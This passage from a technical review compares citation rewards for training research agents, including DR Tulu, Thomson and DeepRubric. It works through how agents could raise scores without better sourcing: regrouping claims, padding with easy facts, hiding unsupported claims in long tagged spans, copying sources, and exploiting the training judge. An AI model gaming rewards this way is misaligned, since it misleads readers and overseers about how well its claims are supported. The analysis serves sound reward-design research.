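If only full support counts, S2 scores 0, the same as a sentence with two useless sources, even though it is the best-cited sentence in the passage. RAGTIME's rule has the same fault because it requires every cited source to support the whole sentence. Counting partial support as 1 avoids this fault and still penalises the source about paint. Counting partial support as 0.5 would give S2 the same score as S3, although S2 needs both of its sources and S3 needs only one.

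The missing rule for uncited text also affects the reward. If S4 counted as a claim with a score of 0, the three rewards in the table would be 0.75, 0.68 and 0.50. If the program scores only tagged text, as the description of the reward suggests, a missing citation does not directly lower the citation reward. The citation reward makes up 15% of the reward for the finished report, and the content criteria make up 70%.

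Dr.Credit also rewards individual research steps, using a different unit. Each time the agent opens web pages, a judge compares them with every criterion for the final report and gives each criterion a credit of 0, 0.2 or 0.5. Only new evidence earns credit, so a second page that named the Leeds firm would normally earn nothing unless it was a materially stronger source. This part of the reward discourages the agent from looking for repeated support, but it doesn't measure whether the report cites the evidence.

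*Chaining the Evidence* (2026) likewise takes its units from the task instead of the answer's text. Its reward for deep search agents splits a question into single steps, then checks whether the agent has identified and correctly cited what each step requires. This suits questions with one answer at the end of a chain of facts. In a long report, it would leave any claim outside that chain unchecked.

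### Claims matched with a whole paragraph's sources

Tags work only if the agent places them correctly. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a judge to extract the claims. Thomson is a family of models for law, tax and journalism that Thomson Reuters, a news and legal information company, trained from open models.

The extractor reads one paragraph at a time. If the paragraph is very short, the program adds neighbouring sentences for context. In a single call, the judge finds the text that makes claims, rewrites it so that it makes sense alone, and splits it into individual claims. Because extraction takes many calls, Chen and colleagues run it once per report and reuse the list of claims for several rewards, including one that measures whether each claim is relevant to the question.

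The reward for factuality checks each claim against all the sources cited in its paragraph. A judge reads these sources in chunks until it reaches a verdict, and the score is the average of the following weights over all claims:

| Outcome | Weight |
|---|---|
| The sources support the claim | 1 |
| The sources partly support it | 0.5 |
| The claim has no citation or no supporting evidence | 0.1 |
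| The sources are irrelevant to it | 0.05 |
| The sources contradict it | 0 |

An uncited claim gets a slightly higher reward than a claim with irrelevant sources, and a contradicted claim gets the lowest. DR Tulu gives 0 in all three cases if the claim needs a citation. Uncited claims are hard to separate from claims with irrelevant sources, because the paper also labels a claim "uncited" when none of the evidence supports it.

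If the bridge passage is one paragraph, the judge compares all six claims with all five sources. Four claims have full support. The claims about cost and traffic each get 0.1 or 0.05, depending on the label, so the score is between 4.1/6 = 0.68 and 4.2/6 = 0.70. S4 no longer counts as uncited, because the other sentences in its paragraph have citations. If source 4 reported the growth in traffic, S4 would get full credit.

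Matching by paragraph is even more lenient than inheritance from the sentence. The writer could shuffle all five markers without changing the score, but a reader who followed the marker after S1 might then find only an article about paint. But the rule suits writers who cite a source once for several sentences, and it avoids having to decide which clause a marker belongs to.

After this check, a second judge rechecks claims that had irrelevant sources or no support. A claim gets full marks if one or more verified claims in the report imply it. A conclusion can therefore pass without repeating the citations for its premises. For example, a report that gave a source for the running time of each "Lord of the Rings" film could state the total in a later paragraph without a citation. DR Tulu's judge would have to decide whether the total needed its own source, whereas Thomson's judge decides whether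 the total follows from the three running times.

A claim promoted in this way can help support another, so the judge may have to follow several steps of reasoning. This makes the method suitable for reports that draw conclusions from many sources, but an early mistake could give full marks to several unsupported claims. The claims about the bridge's cost and traffic would not benefit, since no other claim implies them.

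The factuality reward ignores surplus sources. A separate reward for diversity discourages citing the same source repeatedly:

diversity = number of distinct sources / sum of the square roots of how often the report cites each one

The bridge passage has five sources, each cited once, so its diversity is 5/5 = 1. It would still be 1 without source 5. If the writer split S1 into two sentences and cited source 1 after both, diversity would fall to 5 / (4 + √2), or 0.92. The formula therefore penalises a repeated marker, which might help a reader, but does not penalise a new source that adds nothing. Three other rewards check that cited documents exist, that the name and link in a citation refer to the same document, and that the citation follows the required format.

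Thomson's developers also use whole sentences as units for a different purpose. A judge labels each sentence as material (removing it would change the advice), supporting or non-essential. The reward averages the weights of these labels, so an unnecessary sentence can lower the total reward even if all its claims have good citations. This partly answers the objection that claim-level scores give equal weight to important claims and minor details.

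A reward also has to distinguish good answers from bad ones more reliably than the judge's random variation would. Chen and colleagues test this by having a judge score several answers to the same question, each more than once. They then calculate a signal-to-noise ratio:

ratio² = variance of single scores across answers / variance of repeated scores for the same answer − 1

A ratio of 0 means the apparent differences between answers are only noise, and a ratio of 1 means signal and noise are equally large. The paper uses this test to help choose how many judgments to combine in one call. This matters for claim-level rewards because checking several claims at once saves calls but can cause the judge to make mistakes. A judge can also be consistently wrong, so the paper compares its scores with experts' preferences.

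### The definitions compared

The table lists the rules for the citation rewards and for Thomson's factuality reward.

| Reward | Unit | Sources linked to the unit | Partial support | No citation | Over-citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Sentence | All those cited in the sentence, read together | No credit, and its citations lose points too | −0.2 | −0.2 for each citation that fails ALCE's test |
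| DR Tulu (Shao and colleagues) | Extracted claim, with the method left to the code | All those cited for the claim, read together | F1 of 0.67 | 0 if the claim needs a citation, otherwise 1 | No penalty if another source supports the claim |
| DeepRubric | Cited span; untagged text is an uncited claim | All those named in the tag, read together | F1 of 0.67 | 0 if the claim needs a citation, otherwise 1 | No penalty, and a small bonus for each new source up to six |
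| Dr.Credit | Cited span | All those named in the tag, read together and separately | Some credit, but the amount depends on an unstated rule | No stated rule | A useless source lowers the claim's score |
| Thomson (Chen and colleagues) | Claim extracted from a paragraph | All those cited in the paragraph | 0.5 | 0.1, or 1 if the claim follows from verified claims | No penalty for a useless source, but repeated citations lower a separate score |

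## What does each unit teach a research agent to write?

An agent trained with a citation reward can make its report more trustworthy by finding a source for an unsupported claim or deleting the claim. It can also regroup its sentences, add easy facts or change the spans its citations cover. These changes may raise the reward without helping the reader, and the unit being scored determines which ones do.

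### Moving claims between sentences

Suppose a report contains 12 supported claims and 4 unsupported ones. Claim-level recall is 12/16 = 0.75 however the agent groups the claims into sentences, but sentence-level recall depends heavily on the grouping.

| Arrangement | Sentences | Recall by claim | Recall by sentence, all or nothing | Recall by sentence, half marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three supported claims and one unsupported claim in every sentence | 4 | 0.75 | 0/4 = 0 | 0.50 |
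| One claim per sentence | 16 | 0.75 | 12/16 = 0.75 | 0.75 |
| One supported claim per sentence, with all four unsupported claims in one more | 13 | 0.75 | 12/13 = 0.92 | 0.92 |

The three versions state the same facts and cite the same sources. Under a sentence-level reward, an agent could therefore score higher by writing short sentences for facts it can source and putting the rest in one long sentence. Half marks raise the score of the first version but don't remove the advantage of the third.

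The unit also affects how much the agent gains by deleting an unsupported claim. In the first version, deleting one unsupported claim raises claim-level recall from 0.75 to 0.80 and sentence-level recall from 0 to 0.25, so the sentence-level reward gives a much stronger incentive to delete it. But if a sentence contains two unsupported claims, deleting only one leaves its all-or-nothing score at 0, while claim-level recall rises with each deletion.

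A similar calculation shows when an agent gains by including a claim it is unsure about. If a report has *n* claims and a recall of *R*, adding a claim that has probability *p* of being supported changes the expected recall to:

(*nR* + *p*) / (*n* + 1)

Adding a claim raises the expected recall only if the claim's chance of being supported, *p*, is higher than the current recall, *R*. At a recall of 0.75, adding a claim with an 80% chance of support raises the expected score. At 0.95, adding the same claim lowers it, so an agent that cites well has a reason to leave out difficult claims.

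Under all-or-nothing sentence scoring, adding a doubtful claim to a fully supported sentence can only lower the score, but adding it to a sentence that has already failed doesn't change it. The agent therefore gains most by putting its doubtful claims in the same sentence.

### Padding with easy facts

An agent can't raise claim-level recall by regrouping claims, but it can by adding easy ones. With 12 more supported claims, the report scores 24/28 = 0.86, although it still contains the four unsupported claims.

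Padding can also raise sentence-level recall, but only if the new facts are in their own sentences. In the four-sentence version, 12 new single-claim sentences would raise recall from 0 to 12/16 = 0.75. Adding the same facts to the existing sentences would leave it at 0. A claim-level reward rises in both cases, so the agent can increase it by adding descriptive details that barely lengthen the report. It could also learn to use wording that the extractor splits into many small claims.

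### When the writer draws the spans

An agent that marks its own cited spans can change the units directly. The table applies DR Tulu's formula to several edits of the bridge passage, as an illustration. DR Tulu's developers don't report these calculations. In the table, each sentence is one claim unless the edit changes that, all source IDs are valid, and a span that mixes supported and unsupported facts counts as partially supported.

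| Edit | Average F1 | Citation reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Delete the unsupported cost from S1 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Find and cite a source for the cost | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Move the cost outside the citation tag, where the judge scores it separately | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Delete S4, the uncited sentence about traffic | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Find and cite a source for S4 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Put the traffic claim inside S3's citation tag | 0.78 | 0.87 |
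| Give the lanes and the tracks in S2 separate tags | 0.73 | 0.84 |

Moving the cost outside the tag is the honest way to keep it, because the citation then covers only the year, but this is the only edit that lowers the reward. Leaving the cost under a citation that doesn't support it scores 0.80, and deleting it scores 0.85.

Putting the traffic claim inside S3's tag makes the passage worse, because a reader would expect sources 4 and 5 to mention traffic. Yet the reward rises from 0.80 to 0.87, because the claim no longer counts as a separate failure and is scored as part of a partly supported span. Splitting S2 into two tags also raises the reward, because it counts one success twice. The agent can therefore increase its reward by tagging supported facts in short spans and including unsupported ones in longer spans.

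This reward works only if the judge scores untagged text. If the program ignored that text, the average would exclude S4, and moving the cost outside its tag would raise the reward from 0.93 to 1.00.

Finding a source for the cost claim earns no more reward than deleting it, and for the traffic claim the difference is less than 0.02. The citation reward alone therefore gives the agent little incentive to do more research. That incentive has to come from other parts of the total reward, usually from scoring the report's content.

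In DeepRubric, for example, the citation reward is 20% of the total, so the rise in average F1 from deleting S4 would add about 0.03. Content criteria make up 50%, and Zhu and colleagues report an average of seven per question. If the seven had equal weight and one required the growth in traffic, deleting S4 could take away up to 0.07. Deletion would then lower the total reward, but deleting a fact that the criteria don't mention would still raise it. A fact without a citation can also satisfy the content criteria, so they reward keeping the fact but not citing its source.

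### Adding more sources

Some rewards, such as DR Tulu's, don't penalise useless sources, so an agent that is unsure which of ten search results supports a claim can cite all ten. Dr.Credit penalises this by testing each source separately. Another approach is to limit the number of citations.

Su, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate*, limited citations when they trained two agents to write peer reviews of scientific papers and authors' replies. They penalise "citation stuffing", defined as more than 3.5 citations per source, and usually allow two to five different references. An agent also loses points for duplicate or misnumbered references and for in-text citations that don't match the reference list. A 1-point penalty applies to the whole output if it lists any paper that the agent's searches did not return.

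None of these rules tests whether a paper supports the sentence that cites it. The bridge passage would stay within the limits, with five sources cited once each, even though source 5 is useless. A review that correctly cited two papers four times each would exceed the ratio. The limits suit a short review, but a long report may need to cite one good source many times.

The agents learned the formatting rules quickly. For the reviewing agent, the score for numbering and matching references rose from −0.93 to 0.82 in the first 100 training steps, then settled at about 0.79. The score for citing only papers it had retrieved rose from −0.82 to 0.86, but this took most of the roughly 800-step run. Su and colleagues did not train a version without the stuffing penalty, so we can't tell whether the agents would have added too many citations without it.

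### Choosing answers by their citation score

Selecting the highest-scoring of several answers is a mild way to optimise for an automatic citation score, and it shows the effects of doing so. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest ALCE sentence-level recall. Human annotators then judged the citations. The table compares these answers with ordinary ones.

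| Dataset and measure | Automatic score: ordinary, selected | Human score: ordinary, selected |
|---|---|---|
| ASQA, recall | 75.3, 83.9 | 74.7, 79.3 |
| ASQA, precision | 74.4, 80.8 | 76.6, 81.9 |
| ELI5, recall | 52.8, 63.0 | 50.8, 59.7 |
| ELI5, precision | 50.4, 60.6 | 52.4, 60.6 |

The citations improved, but by less than the automatic scores indicated. On ASQA, automatic recall rose by 8.6 points and human-judged recall by 4.6, so only about half of the apparent gain was real. On ELI5, they rose by 10.2 and 8.9 points. Some overstatement is expected, because choosing the highest of four imperfect scores favours answers in which the automatic judge has missed a fault.

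The content hardly changed. The share of expected short answers covered on ASQA fell from 40.4% to 40.2%, and the share of reference claims covered on ELI5 fell from 12.0% to 11.4%.

Reinforcement learning applies far more pressure than this. The final DR Tulu run took 4,000 steps, each with eight reports on each of 32 questions, or about a million reports in total. A flaw that the judge misses in a few selected answers could become routine in the model's writing if training rewarded it this often.

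### Copying and restating sources

Copying a source produces excellent citation scores with any unit. In ALCE, copied passages received near-perfect scores. Shao and colleagues give verbatim copying to maximise citation precision as an example of reward hacking, which is behaviour that raises the reward without achieving what the reward was meant to encourage.

As a defence, they revise the content criteria during training. A language model compares the eight reports on a question and writes new criteria that separate good reports from bad ones. Some of these are negative, so a report that copies its sources could lose points. The program keeps up to five of the new criteria, choosing those on which the reports' scores vary most.

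This can work as long as some reports copy and others don't. If all eight copied equally, a criterion against copying would give them the same score, and the program would discard the criterion. In a small test on one question, a similar process reduced the number of answers containing irrelevant computer code. Shao and colleagues don't report how often DR Tulu copied or how much the criteria reduced copying.

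One of DR Tulu's published answers, to a question about how a variant of a migraine-linked gene causes disease, contains something close to the padding described above. Its final assessment, that the variant probably causes a harmful gain of function, is in an untagged sentence. Four short tagged statements follow, including one that a public database classifies the variant as pathogenic, but none of them states the conclusion. If the judge gave the conclusion 0 and each tagged statement 1, the average F1 would be 0.80, compared with 0 for the conclusion alone. The answer also restates the link between this type of migraine and gain-of-function variants at least five times, always citing the same source.

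The citation reward may not have caused this style. Before reinforcement learning, DR Tulu was trained on example answers written largely by GPT-5, and one of the published examples also restates untagged sentences in tagged ones. Training with the reward did not remove the style, and the reward's formula gives the agent no incentive to drop it.

### What happened to citation scores in training

DR Tulu and DeepRubric both start from Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, and use a claim-level citation reward. The table shows their results on SQAv2, a benchmark of 100 questions about scientific literature. "Content" measures how well an answer covers what it should contain. Zhu and colleagues report the scores for DR Tulu at 1,000 and 1,900 steps, and Shao and colleagues report those for the final model.

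| Model and stage | Citation precision | Citation recall | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with search tools | 53.7 | 40.3 | 42.8 |
| DR Tulu, after learning from examples | 65.3 | 51.6 | 81.4 |
| DR Tulu, 1,000 steps | 90.6 | 76.1 | 84.8 |
| DR Tulu, 1,900 steps | 88.6 | 73.7 | 89.6 |
| DR Tulu, final model | 90.5 | 71.6 | 92.4 |
| DeepRubric, after learning from examples | 83.9 | 61.4 | 78.4 |
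| DeepRubric, 75 steps | 89.3 | 72.1 | 85.3 |
| DeepRubric, 140 steps | 91.5 | 72.2 | 86.4 |

Both agents cited much better after reinforcement learning. DR Tulu's gains are unlikely to come only from exploiting its training judge, GPT-4.1-mini, because the benchmark uses a different judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Shao and colleagues used the citation reward for about a third of the run. They turned it off after step 650 because it had stopped improving and its many calls to the judge greatly slowed training. They turned it back on for steps 3,350 to 4,000 because the citations had gotten worse.

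The scores only partly fit this account. Between steps 1,000 and 1,900, with the reward off, precision fell by 2.0 points and recall by 2.4. In the final model, precision had recovered, but recall had fallen further. The content score rose throughout, so the reports may have covered more material that was hard to source. Differences of about two points on 100 questions could also be noise.

Shao and colleagues also tested the citation reward more directly, by continuing training from step 650 to step 1,300 with and without it. The average over four benchmarks was 60.6 with the reward and 61.2 without. On SQAv2, where half of the score comes from citations, the agent scored 86.4 with the reward and 86.7 without. The agent thus kept its citation habits for at least 650 steps after the reward stopped. The experiment doesn't show whether it would have learned them without the reward, because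 both versions had already trained with it.

Training rewards can also be a poor guide to report quality. When Shao and colleagues skipped the stage where the agent learns from examples, it earned a higher total reward in training but did much worse on the benchmarks. They suggest the agent may have exploited preferences of the training judge that other judges don't share.

The weight of the citation reward also affects performance. *Chaining the Evidence* trained a 4-billion-parameter search agent with citation-aware reward weights from 0 to 0.5. Performance peaked at 0.3 and then declined, which the paper attributes to the agent being distracted from finding the right answer. The agent receives this reward only when its final answer is correct, so it can't earn the reward by citing good sources on the way to a wrong answer. Rewards for long reports would need some other condition.

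### The missing comparison of sentences and claims

No published experiment appears to have trained the same research agent once with a sentence-level citation reward and once with a claim-level one. DR Tulu and DeepRubric score claims or spans, while the 2024 sentence-level reward was applied to a much older model and short answers. Comparing their results would not isolate the effect of the unit.

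A controlled test would change only the unit and keep the same starting model, questions, judge and rule for linking citations. *Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this design for video captioning. All its reinforcement-learning versions start from one model, and only the reward changes, from a single score for the whole caption to measures based on its claims. For citations, researchers would also need to score the finished reports by both units and record their length and the number of claims per sentence. Otherwise they could mistake padding, or regrouping claims into different sentences, for better sourcing.

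The nearest evidence comes from training models to make fewer factual errors. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, compared two rewards on Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters:

| | Whole-response reward | Claim-level reward (VeriScore) |
|---|---|---|
| What the judge checks | The response as a whole, in one call | Each extracted claim separately |
| Reward | 1 if the retrieved documents contradict nothing in it, otherwise 0 | The percentage of claims that are correct |
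| Evidence | Eight passages of 512 tokens | Four passages of 256 tokens per claim |

Under the whole-response reward, regrouping sentences or adding easy facts does not raise the score. A response with one contradicted claim scores 0 until the model removes or corrects that claim.

The whole-response reward produced more accurate long answers. Chen and colleagues report that the larger model's share of incorrect claims fell from 76.2% to 45.8% with the whole-response reward and to 51.7% with the claim-level reward. They give a lower starting figure of 61.9% in their results section, so the exact levels are uncertain. For the smaller model, the share fell by 43.0% with the whole-response reward and by 29.1% with the claim-level reward. The evaluation counted claims, which should have favoured the claim-level reward.

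Scores on AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow instructions, fell by 1.4% with the whole-response reward and by 22.8% with the claim-level one. Chen and colleagues argue that a graded reward gives credit for changes of style and is more sensitive to errors in retrieval and checking. The whole-response check was two to four times faster because the judge didn't have to process documents again for each claim.

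An all-or-nothing reward could encourage a model to say as little as possible, since a response without factual claims contradicts nothing. Chen and colleagues reduce this risk with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In long answers, the trained model made nearly as many correct claims as before and far fewer false ones. On short questions where it could answer "I don't know", it did so more often, and the larger model's rate of wrong answers fell from 60.6% to 27.6%.

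These results don't establish that larger units make better citation rewards, because the two rewards also differ in how they award credit. Either difference might account for the improvement. The unit doesn't determine how credit is awarded, since a program could extract claims and still give 1 only if all of them passed, and a judge could read the whole response and give a graded score.

The whole-response reward is also based on contradictions rather than support, and the answers have no citations. The bridge passage would score 1 if no retrieved document contradicted it, even though neither its cost claim nor its traffic claim has a source. An agent trained this way could learn to make claims that are hard to contradict, whether or not it has evidence for them.

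The same rule is also harder to use for research reports because they are long. If each of 300 claims independently passes with probability 0.99, the whole report passes only about 5% of the time. In a group of eight reports, all eight would fail about two-thirds of the time. The training algorithm used here scores each report relative to its group's average, so eight zeros would provide no training signal. Applying an all-or-nothing rule to each sentence avoids this problem, since a sentence with three such claims would pass 97% of the time, but it again lets the agent gain by regrouping its claims.
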